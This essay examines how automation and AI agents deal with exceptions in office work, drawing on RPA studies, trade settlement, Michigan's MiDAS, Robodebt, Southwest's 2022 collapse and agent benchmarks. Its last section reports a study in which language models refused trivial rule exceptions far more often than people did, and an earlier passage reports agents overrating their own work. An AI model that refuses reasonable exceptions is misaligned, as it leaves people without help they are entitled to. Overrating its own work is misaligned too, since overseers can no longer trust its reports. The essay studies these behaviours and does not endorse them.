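The audits show little sign that exceptions contributed to the shortfalls, but the auditors were examining management and did not analyze individual cases. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) examines the cases handled by 12 bots, ten at banks and two that handled staff attendance. Each bot had between 90 and 1,650 cases. Seven bots completed more than 90% of their cases, and the other five completed 82%, 69%, 57%, 19% and 5%.

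Průcha did not report why cases failed, so the results do not distinguish an application with missing data from a crashed program. The trouble-free bots had been running for more than two years and their developers had improved them several times, while the troubled ones had only just gone live. The difference could reflect the ordinary problems of new software, or developers adding a branch to the script each time a new exception turned up. A non-random sample of 12 bots is not enough to tell which.

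Průcha also found that the more a bot's processing time varied from case to case, the fewer cases it completed (correlation −0.91). A manager could therefore use timing to identify the bots that needed attention before anyone had looked into the failed cases.

For *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, which shares its main title with Alexiou's article, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues interviewed accountants and auditors, who described a wider set of problems. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, companies used bots as a "Band-Aid" instead of repairing faulty systems, introduced them without adequate security, and underestimated their cost. They also struggled to balance central control with local initiative, and their employees began to forget how the work was done.

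Two of these complaints relate indirectly to exceptions, though none is that bots meet too many of them. If a faulty system produces exceptions, a bot that works around the fault leaves the cause in place. Employees who have forgotten how a task works will also find it harder to settle the cases the bot hands back.

Some companies gave up routine automation too. McKinsey describes a large financial-services organization that put bots on labor-intensive back-office work while also trying out chatbots and machine learning. Nobody could tell the staff how these tools would fit together or how to train people for the new way of working. The bots performed poorly and disrupted the existing routine, and after some months the staff went back to processing everything manually.

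Premise 3 is therefore correct as a description, and some companies left the less common cases to people on purpose. One professional-services organization that McKinsey considers a success decided in advance which types of transaction its first release would handle, and it redeployed 30% of its staff capacity, as it had predicted. But people also kept a great deal of work that bots could have done, such as looking up vendors on websites. Exceptions therefore protected only some of the work that people still did after RPA.

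### Where automation did well

The IRS had much better results when the cases were nearly identical. In 2020, it had to modify clauses in its contracts because federal legislation had changed. Federal News Network reports that bots made nearly 1,500 modifications in 72 hours, work that would have taken a year manually. They also emailed the changes to vendors and filed the documents. Because the same legislation prompted all the modifications, there were presumably few variants to program.

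Savings also depend on volume. Telkomsel, the largest telecommunications company in Indonesia, had automated about 100 processes by 2021 with RPA and software that reads documents. It told Deloitte that this saved more than 110,000 hours a month, or about 1,100 hours per process. HUD's working bots saved about 12 hours a month each. Telkomsel's figure is self-reported, and HUD's example is a good reason to be cautious about such figures. But even if the true saving were a tenth as large, each process would save about nine times as much as one of HUD's bots.

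Other companies changed the work before automating it. A North American bank described in McKinsey's article redesigned how it compiles its financial reports. It removed one round of approval and the unnecessary handoffs between five teams, then automated 70% of the steps. Processing time fell from 12–15 days to 6–8. Information can go missing or teams can disagree at each handoff, so removing one also removes the exceptions that would have arisen there.

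### Standard formats and straight-through rates

Straight-through processing is most advanced in the settlement of financial trades. When a fund manager buys shares for several clients, the manager specifies how many shares each client gets, the broker confirms the details of the trade, and the customer's side then has to affirm them. According to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, the manager or the bank that holds the client's assets can affirm the trade, or a central matching service can do it automatically.

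A matching service works like the three-way match in the invoice office, except that both sides have agreed beforehand on what each field means. The manager and the broker send their versions of the trade to the service, which compares them field by field. If the versions match, the software affirms the trade and nobody has to read it. If the broker has recorded 5,000 shares and the manager 500, the trade is an exception, and people at the two firms have to resolve it.

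DTCC, the company at the center of this system, publishes affirmation rates in *Equities by the Numbers*. Before the United States shortened its settlement deadline in May 2024, the industry affirmed 88.39% of trades by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. In April 2026 the rate was 94.80%, and the share of trades that missed the cutoff had fallen by more than half, from 11.6% to 5.2%.

A small percentage can still mean a lot of work. DTCC's system received about 3 million confirmations a day in April 2026, so if the 5.2% applies to all of them, about 157,000 a day missed the cutoff. Some were probably just late, and others would have needed someone to investigate.

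The improvement came partly from standard formats and partly from the shorter deadline, which gave firms a strong incentive to affirm trades promptly. Regulation also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Straight-through processing by clearing agencies that provide a central matching service* requires these agencies to have policies that promote straight-through processing and to report on them every year.

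The industry is still refining its formats. DTCC is aligning its messages with ISO 20022, an international standard for financial data, and removing redundant data from them (DTCC, 2026). Recording each fact only once prevents exceptions in which two fields conflict and somebody has to find out which is right.

Online forms can do something similar for customers, because a form can reject an incomplete entry while the person who can complete it is still there. EY claimed that combining RPA with online self-service gave nearly 100% straight-through processing and two to three times the benefits of RPA alone, though it was promoting its own tools for doing this.

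US health insurance has also adopted standard formats. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 required the government to set standards for electronic transactions, including claims. Software can therefore return a claim with a missing code before anyone at the insurer looks at it. But a complete claim can still lead to a dispute over whether the patient needed the treatment.

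Suppose 500 of the invoice office's 10,000 monthly invoices fail the match, 200 of them because the order number is missing or the supplier has listed the items differently from the order. The office could set up a website where suppliers turn an order into an invoice, with the order number, items and prices already filled in. The swab-kit supplier, for example, could no longer list the cup and the swab as separate items. This would eliminate the 200 exceptions without a bot or agent having to settle them, and raise the share of invoices that pass the match from 95% to 97%.

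However, standardization also misses some infrequent cases. Suppliers who send 50 invoices a month will learn to use the website, but one who bills twice a year may keep sending a PDF. In securities, trades pass through a central company and a regulator can set deadlines for everyone, whereas an accounts department usually has to persuade its suppliers one at a time. The website would also not resolve the other 300 exceptions, such as the bill for 100 desks when the dock recorded 80. The order number and price on that bill were already correct, and someone still has to find out where the other 20 desks are.

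## The exception queue

The work left by the missing desks ends up in the exception queue, the list of cases that the automation has escalated, or passed to people. An agent's value to the office depends partly on which cases it escalates and on whether anyone has time for them.

### What happens to a case in the queue

An invoice may enter the queue because it fails a rule, as the invoice for the desks did, or because a bot cannot find a field. An agent may escalate a case because it is unsure of its answer. A supplier may phone to complain about a short payment, which reopens a case that the software had closed.

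The software then assigns the case to someone, either by type of exception or, as the bank did after its reorganization, by account. Taking the oldest case first is simple, but it may be better to handle a $9,000 bill due tomorrow before a $20 one from last week.

The clerk who opens the invoice for the desks sees the mismatched quantities and the reason for the hold, but not where the other 20 desks are. If an agent escalated the case, it should pass on whatever it has found, because a clerk who gets only the label "low confidence" has to repeat the search.

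Suppose the dock confirms that the 20 desks went upstairs. The clerk enters the missing receipt, the software reruns the match, and the invoice passes. The clerk could instead override the hold, if the office allows it. The supplier would get its money just as quickly, but the receipts would still be wrong. Unless the clerk records a reason, nobody will be able to tell later whether 50 similar holds had the same cause.

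### The escalation rule

An agent that escalates everything saves little labor, and one that escalates nothing leaves all its mistakes in the accounts. C. K. Chow worked out the best compromise in 1970, for programs that classify things and can decline to answer. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, if the reviewer always catches the error. The office should therefore escalate when

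*p* > *R* ÷ *L*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $500, the agent should settle a case alone only if its chance of being wrong is at most 1%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining to answer varies from case to case. In an office, the loss from an error also varies. Paying $90 each for 20 desks that never arrived would lose $1,800, which lowers the threshold for review to about 0.3%. For a $20 box of pens, the threshold is 25%. If reviewers missed half of the errors, each threshold would double, because each review would prevent half as much loss on average.

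The rule works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Suppose an agent reports 99.5% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, so the office accepts them all and expects to lose $2,500. If only 96% are right, the 40 errors cost $20,000, whereas reviewing every answer would have cost $5,000.

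*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that an agent's confidence estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, an answer with an 88% chance of being right is treated the same as one with a 96% chance. But a 99% threshold leaves little room for error in the estimate. In 200 answers, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time makes one mistake on average, and one that is right 98.5% of the time makes three. The office would need to check far more than 200 answers to tell the two agents apart.

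An office can correct for consistent overconfidence. If answers marked 99.5% confident are right 96% of the time, and answers marked 99.9% confident are right 99.5% of the time, the office can accept only those marked 99.9%. This does not work if an agent is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong.

Silent errors distort the figures the office would use for such a correction. Suppliers complain when they are underpaid, but fewer will report being overpaid. If 2% of the agent's answers are wrong and only a quarter of the errors come to light, the office sees an error rate of 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold, so it stops reviewing these cases, which saves $5 on each but loses an average of $10. The office can find the true rate only by checking some of the cases that nobody escalated or complained about.

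### When the queue grows

Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty, as if a reviewer were always available, but an exception queue has a limited staff. The invoice office handles 10,000 invoices a month, or about 500 a working day, and 20% are exceptions, so 100 exceptions arrive each day. Five people each clear one every 20 minutes, or 24 in an eight-hour day. Together they can handle 120 a day, so the queue is stable.

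If the exception rate rises to 25% and stays there, 125 exceptions arrive each day and the backlog grows by five a day. It reaches about 100 cases after a month and 1,250 after a year of 250 working days, when a new exception waits more than ten working days for someone to open it. The staff were busy 83% of the time before the change, so a manager might have thought there was plenty of slack.

When staff cannot review every case, reviewing one means leaving another unreviewed, so a review effectively costs more than $5. Suppose the least risky case they still have time for has an expected loss of $8. A new case then deserves a review only if its expected loss is higher, which raises the threshold for a $500 error from 1% to 1.6%. The office should release the cases with the smallest expected loss without review, rather than those at the back of the queue.

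Exceptions also arrive in bursts, because they often share a cause. If each of the 500 daily invoices had an independent 20% chance of failing, the office would usually get about 80 to 120 exceptions a day, and more than the staff could clear on only about one day in a hundred. But if a supplier that sends 200 invoices a day changes the format of its order numbers, all 200 may fail instead of the usual 40. The office then gets 260 exceptions that day and ends it with 140 uncleared. The staff can clear only 20 extra cases a day, so they need seven more days to catch up, even if someone fixes the format overnight.

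An agent can make the queue shorter and still leave the office more exposed to bursts. Suppose it settles 60 of the 100 daily exceptions, mostly easy ones that took clerks 10 minutes each. The other 40 take 35 minutes each, or 1,400 minutes. Three clerks have 1,440 minutes a day, so the manager moves two of the five to other work. If the agent is then unavailable for one day, all 100 exceptions go to the three remaining clerks. That is 2,000 minutes of work, so they finish the day 560 minutes behind. With 40 spare minutes a day, they need 14 working days to catch up.

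### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software settle cases that should have gone to a person. In October 2013, the agency began using the software, called MiDAS, to look for benefit fraud. The ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by claimants in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked.

MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the total down by week, the software spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a waiter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, so he would appear to have worked throughout his claim.

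The software then flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire. People who had chosen paperless mail got a generic email that did not mention fraud, and the agency kept writing to postal addresses that had returned its letters. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not, the agency found that they had intentionally misled it. MiDAS also classed a claim as fraudulent if the claimant chose "I needed the money" from a list of explanations, even if they had denied giving false information.

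A missing reply is an ordinary exception, since the person may be hiding something, may have moved or may never have seen the email. MiDAS treated it as proof of intent, and the penalty was usually four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, received a bill for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. If a review took an hour of an investigator's time and cost $50, Chow's rule would call for one whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.14%. That threshold counts the claimant's loss, but an agency that counted only its own costs could decide against a review, because a wrongful finding brings in money.

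The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases whose claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings resolved by computer and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Overall, it reversed about 70%. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the first 22,427 automatic cases the agency reviewed, according to Associated Press (2017).

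The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal does not mean that the claimant owed nothing. Appeals had caught few of the errors because only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through one. An office that measured its error rate by complaints would have missed nearly all of the wrong findings.

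The agency's figures also show the limits of putting a person somewhere in the process. Investigators' cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between 44% and 85% does not measure how much they helped. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees and data as the software. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one part of the review, on cases with some staff involvement, to averaged wages. One of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", although that reluctance had acted as a check.

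MiDAS followed fixed rules, so its record is weak evidence of how well a language model would judge a claimant's intent. An agent could read a written explanation and notice that letters were being returned. It could not determine which weeks the waiter had worked unless the employer supplied the figures, which the agency often had trouble getting. An agent instructed to treat silence as fraud might make the same findings as MiDAS.

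### Robodebt

The Australian government removed a queue of manual reviews that was too slow for its plans. Its welfare department had long compared people's reported earnings with their tax records. Officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, according to the overview of a Royal Commission's report, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The scheme that became known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went online in September 2016. It covered more than 850,000 possible overpayments, according to the law journal LSJ. At the old rate, officers would have needed more than 42 years to review them. The department wanted to make as many interventions in a week as it usually made in a year, according to Information Age.

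It replaced the officers' checks with income averaging, much as Michigan had. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, says the department calculated some debts from averaged tax data when a difference between the two sets of figures remained unexplained. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have had undeclared income in all 13 fortnights of her claim.

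Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the Commission found that they had rarely done so, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes years later, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors. This moved the work of investigating from the department to recipients, so it no longer appeared in any official's queue.

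The Commission also found that this use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on this basis, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

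A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. Better software would not have made the method lawful, so the scheme is weak evidence that agents would fail at this work. Agents might have removed the reason for averaging. If they could request payslips, read them and compare them with each fortnight's claim, the department could have examined 850,000 files in roughly the old way. But agents would also let a department send debt notices much faster than people can contest them. Robodebt shows that a government can keep doing this for years after the public starts to object.

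### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest is a better example of a queue that collapsed under a burst. Between December 21, 2022 and January 2, 2023, the airline canceled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers. In his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), traces the collapse to a winter storm that hit Denver and Chicago Midway at the same time. About a quarter of the airline's flight crews are based there.

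Crews usually work three-day assignments across the network. A crew that cannot leave Denver on the first day also misses its flights from other cities on the second and third, so one cancellation creates several exceptions. Schedulers normally use software to fill these gaps. As the storm moved east, Southwest canceled more and more flights shortly before departure, and the schedulers fell behind in updating crew assignment records. The software could not reassign crews without current records, so it became less useful as the backlog grew.

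The schedulers also needed information from the crews. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), the president of the pilots' union told the same hearing that crews spent hours on hold and that schedulers tracked them manually. The airline flew 517 empty planes to reposition crews and aircraft, and more than 350 pilots finished their assignments away from their home base.

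Murray blamed years of underinvestment and pointed to a similar failure in October 2021, while Watterson stressed that the software had kept running. Both had interests to protect, but their accounts of how the breakdown happened largely agree. Murray added that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble, which suggests that the problem was how Southwest used it.

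The airline eventually reduced new exceptions by canceling two-thirds of its flights from December 27 to 29. This gave it time to put crews and aircraft back in position, and it returned to a nearly normal schedule on December 30. An accounts department could not easily do the same, because it cannot stop suppliers from sending invoices.

Much of the schedulers' work was finding out where crew members were and entering it in a system. Agents that could take hundreds of calls at once might have kept those records current, so the episode gives no reason to think that agents would handle a burst worse than people. It does show that extra capacity has to reach the bottleneck. If the agents had only proposed changes and the same schedulers had approved each one, the backlog might have grown just as fast. If the agents had reassigned crews using records that were several hours old, they could have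 sent pilots to planes that had already left.

Southwest's customers also had to queue. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), which imposed a $140 million penalty, the airline's call center was at times so full that callers got a busy signal. Southwest also built a website for refund requests, which asked for a first name, last name and confirmation number. If a passenger typed the letter O instead of a zero, the site treated the request as invalid but showed no error message. Thousands of people thought they had applied for a refund, but nobody was processing their requests. Southwest paid them after the department's auditors found the problem. The airline denied breaking the law and argued that a request with the wrong details was incomplete.

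The US Department of Transportation later gave Southwest credit for $11 million of the penalty because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations center, including tools for crew recovery. The department noted in *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) that Southwest had risen from sixth to third in punctuality among the ten largest US airlines. That ranking measures ordinary operations and does not show how the new tools would perform in another storm like the one in 2022.

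An agent could probably have corrected most of the mistyped confirmation numbers by comparing them with the passenger list. For the doubtful ones, someone would have had to ask the passenger, but the website had not collected a phone number or an email address.

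## How agents handle exceptions in tests and in use

Mistyped confirmation numbers are easy exceptions, because the passenger list usually shows what the customer meant. Premise 4 of the argument from exceptions, which is supported partly by arithmetic, is that agents face the same long tail of exceptions as older software and are unreliable on it as a whole.

### How errors compound

An agent settles an exception in many steps. For the missing desks, it might open the invoice, find the order, read the delivery note, search the mailbox, write to the dock and wait for an answer. If each of *n* steps goes right with probability *p*, and all of them have to, the agent settles the case with probability *p*ⁿ.

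| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step fails almost one in five 20-step cases. To complete 99% of these cases correctly, it could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

The formula assumes that every error is permanent. But agents can notice mistakes and correct them, as one did in the ServiceNow study after its badly formatted requests produced error messages. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs 80% of those mistakes. Then only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. If it repaired 95% of them, the rate would be 95%.

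The formula also assumes that errors fall on steps at random, but they may cluster in hard cases. Suppose an agent handles ten cases of 20 steps each and makes errors on 5% of the steps, or ten errors in all. If the errors fall at random, the agent completes three or four of the cases without an error. If all ten occur in the same confusing case, it completes nine.

Some evidence suggests that longer work is not always harder for agents. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer. Hours of human work are not the same as steps taken by an agent, but if errors simply compounded, agents would be expected to do worse on longer projects.

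Self-correction works only when the agent can detect that something is wrong. A failed login produces an error message, but a wrong guess about where 20 desks went does not. The center, a nonprofit that built the test with the data company Scale AI, found that agents overrated their own work. It added a second agent, a critic, to open the files and check them against the client's instructions. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out, and the results improved.

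The center had less success with an agent as the final judge. It tuned the judge to agree with human evaluators on four older models, whose projects the humans had accepted 3.3% of the time. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the projects, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The judge overlooked such problems partly because it was weak at using the same professional software as the agents it was judging.

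### Scores on office tasks

An agent can resolve an exception, escalate it or mishandle it. Most tests report only a success rate, which counts both escalation and mishandling as failures. Suppose two agents each resolve 80 exceptions out of 100. The first escalates 18 and mishandles two, and the second mishandles 20. If reviewing an escalated exception costs $5 and an error costs $500, the first agent's failures cost $1,090 and the second's cost $10,000, though both agents score 80%.

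| Test | Work | Best success rate | Date of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Jobs in a simulated software company | 30% | 2025 |
| CRMArena-Pro | Sales and customer service, one exchange | about 58% | 2025 |
| CRMArena-Pro | The same, over several exchanges | 35% | 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 2.5%, then 15.8% | 2025, then mid-2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 professional workflows | 45.9% | late 2026 |

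*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a small imaginary company with its own internal websites and data. The agents had to browse the web, write code, run programs and communicate with simulated coworkers. The best agent finished 30% of the tasks by itself, mostly the simpler ones.

Salesforce's *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) is closer to an office that deals with exceptions. It has 19 kinds of expert-checked task in sales, customer service and the preparation of quotes. Agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they got the whole request at once, but only about 35% of the time when they had to talk to a simulated customer over several messages. They did best on workflow execution, where the leading agents succeeded more than 83% of the time in a single exchange, but older software already does this kind of work well. The drop over several messages is more relevant to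 exceptions, which often occur because somebody else has the missing fact, as when an office has to ask the loading dock where its desks are.

These scores belong to models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the agents an office could buy in late 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how fast such scores can change. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent produced work as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Most of the examples the center describes involve design software, video or 3D models, so the scores reflect skill with those tools more than judgment on an unusual invoice.

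Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a more recent test, covers long professional workflows from 55 lines of business. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks, and the next four models, from three other companies, passed between 41.8% and 43.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%, which presumably includes credit for tasks it did not pass. As with OSWorld 2.0, agents often did most of a job but missed something important.

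In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher gave an AI system some of his regular tasks, and it failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger set of the staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because an agent can fail a task as a whole and still meet many of its criteria. The staff judged the work by the standards they expect of one another.

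Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that agents could take over a profession. The tests are especially limited as a measure of how agents handle exceptions. An invoice often becomes an exception because a document is missing or wrong, whereas a self-contained task comes with everything the agent needs, so an agent could do very well on these tests without ever having to decide that it needed to ask somebody.

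### Doing the same task twice

An agent with an 80% success rate on exceptions might always handle eight kinds out of ten and always fail on the other two, or it might have an 80% chance of handling each kind. An office would much prefer the first agent, because it could send the other two kinds to a clerk.

Tau-bench, a customer service test from 2024, proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a database to issue refunds, change bookings and cancel orders, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. With five attempts, an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks still scores 80%, while an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task scores 0.8⁵, or 33%. The second agent scores 99.97% on another measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. A programmer who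 can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that works may care about pass@k. An accounts department usually pays an invoice once, so it cares about whether the first attempt succeeds and whether the next will go the same way.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on tau-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistance with 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers measured consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

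All the models scored low. Agents that could do a task often failed at it on another attempt, even when the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers (which is impossible for some reasoning models). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. That would matter little to a supplier who gets the right payment, but it makes the work harder to audit.

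Rabanser and colleagues also simulated some of the system exceptions an office agent would meet. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example with a timeout or a login error, and most models succeeded nearly as often as they did without the failures. Most also handled renamed fields and changed date formats well. The researchers note that they tested only some of the changes an agent might encounter.

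The agents had more trouble with changes in wording. The researchers rewrote each instruction in five ways without changing the meaning, as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Some models did noticeably worse on the rewritten instructions, although the latest models generally did a little better. This weakness would probably affect exceptions more than routine work, because ordinary invoices arrive on familiar forms, while suppliers explain a missing delivery in their own words.

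The researchers concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Their measure of reliability excludes the success rate, so an agent can become much more useful without becoming more reliable by that measure. If an agent's success rate on invoices rises from 60% to 95%, the office makes far fewer wrong payments, even if the agent's consistency score doesn't improve.

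The evidence from tau-bench is also thin. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26, each of which is almost 4% of the total. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy considerably and made them look less overconfident, since an agent that is sure of a right answer seems overconfident if the key is wrong. An office that graded an agent against its clerks' past decisions could misjudge it in the same way, because some of those decisions would have been wrong.

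### Knowing which cases to escalate

Chow's rule requires a good estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's.

But good calibration is not enough to choose cases for review. Suppose an agent settles 70% of exceptions correctly and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but the office can't tell which 30% to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination. They compared every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident in the success. An agent whose confidence carried no information would get about half of the pairs right. Discrimination generally improved in newer models on tau-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models did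 worse than older ones. Agents are therefore worst at identifying their own mistakes on the more open-ended tasks, where an office would most need them to.

According to *Learning from Accountants* (2026), PredictAP, an invoice product already on the market, reports its confidence in the vendor, property and account it predicts for each invoice, and sends the invoice to a person when that confidence is lowest. The article cautions that calibration measures describe a model's predictions in general and do not guarantee that the confidence score on a particular prediction is reliable.

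Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied what accountants do with uncertain cases. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's accounting software. The software suggests a category for each transaction and attaches a confidence score. It is narrower than an agent that chooses all its own steps, but the accountant's position is much like that of a clerk with a queue of exceptions.

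Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the software's confidence score was low. Less experienced ones were more likely to accept suggestions marked as uncertain, and so gained less from the software, according to an article from Stanford's business school. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants still tended to follow the software's suggestions when it offered conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction. An error may therefore enter the accounts even when the software has escalated the case.

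Experienced accountants also differed in what they delegated to AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the study, quotes a working version of the paper in which an increase of one standard deviation in experience went with 6% more use of AI for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. An accrual records a cost in the month it arises, before the bill comes. If the invoice office uses electricity in December and gets the bill in January, someone has to estimate December's cost.

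Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. They also spent about 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or roughly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Users and non-users may have differed in other ways, such as the size of their clients. In a small pilot experiment, however, Choi and Xie assigned the AI at random, and participants given the AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately.

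The field data show who intervened in uncertain cases, but not how many exceptions were resolved correctly. The study measures quality partly by the number of different accounts in which a firm records its transactions, and this number rose by 12% with AI. A more detailed ledger is useful, but a transaction can be recorded in a very specific account and still be in the wrong one.

### Sensible exceptions to a rule

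All these cases have a right answer, even if it is hard to find. With other exceptions, the agent has to decide whether to follow the rule at all. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave people and language models the same ten situations, each with a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. In another, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01.

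Each situation had six versions, from a serious violation of the rule to a trivial one. The flour, for example, cost $25 in the most serious version. The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States through an online platform, and each person saw one version of every situation, so about 50 people answered each of the 60 questions. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions repeatedly. The researchers compared how often people and models refused to make the exception.

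People considered how badly the request broke the rule. When a delivery address was 15 miles outside the permitted area, 90.6% refused to approve the delivery, but when it was 0.01 miles outside, 59.6% approved. Of those asked about the flour at $10.01, 92.3% would buy it, and 72.7% would accept the torn shirt. The models refused nearly every request, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people on all 60 questions, Anthropic's on 58, Meta's on 55 and Google's on 48.

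Better instructions did little to bring the models' decisions closer to people's. The researchers told some models to reason from a particular ethical theory, and the models used it to justify the refusal. GPT-4o, asked to consider the consequences of paying the extra cent, cited the risk of upsetting the friend. Asking the smaller GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

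The researchers got much better results by fine-tuning two models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Some versions learned from people's yes-or-no answers, and others from answers that included people's reasons, such as "They received damaged goods". The table gives the average gap between each model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
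|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other situations | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, 50 answers with reasons did more than 303 answers without them. For Gemini, which got 303 of each, the yes-or-no answers worked slightly better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues emphasize the value of explanations, but the two models together support a weaker conclusion, that examples of human decisions help and that reasons help some models more. (GPT-4o's averages also cover fewer situations than Gemini's in some rows.)

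The last row is the most interesting for an office. A model trained on people's reasoning about one situation, such as the flour, made decisions closer to people's in the nine others. The researchers checked whether the models had simply learned to answer yes more often and concluded that they had not. If this result carries over to office work, a company would not need examples of every rare kind of exception. If its clerks had written down their reasons, it could train a model on a few hundred of their decisions.

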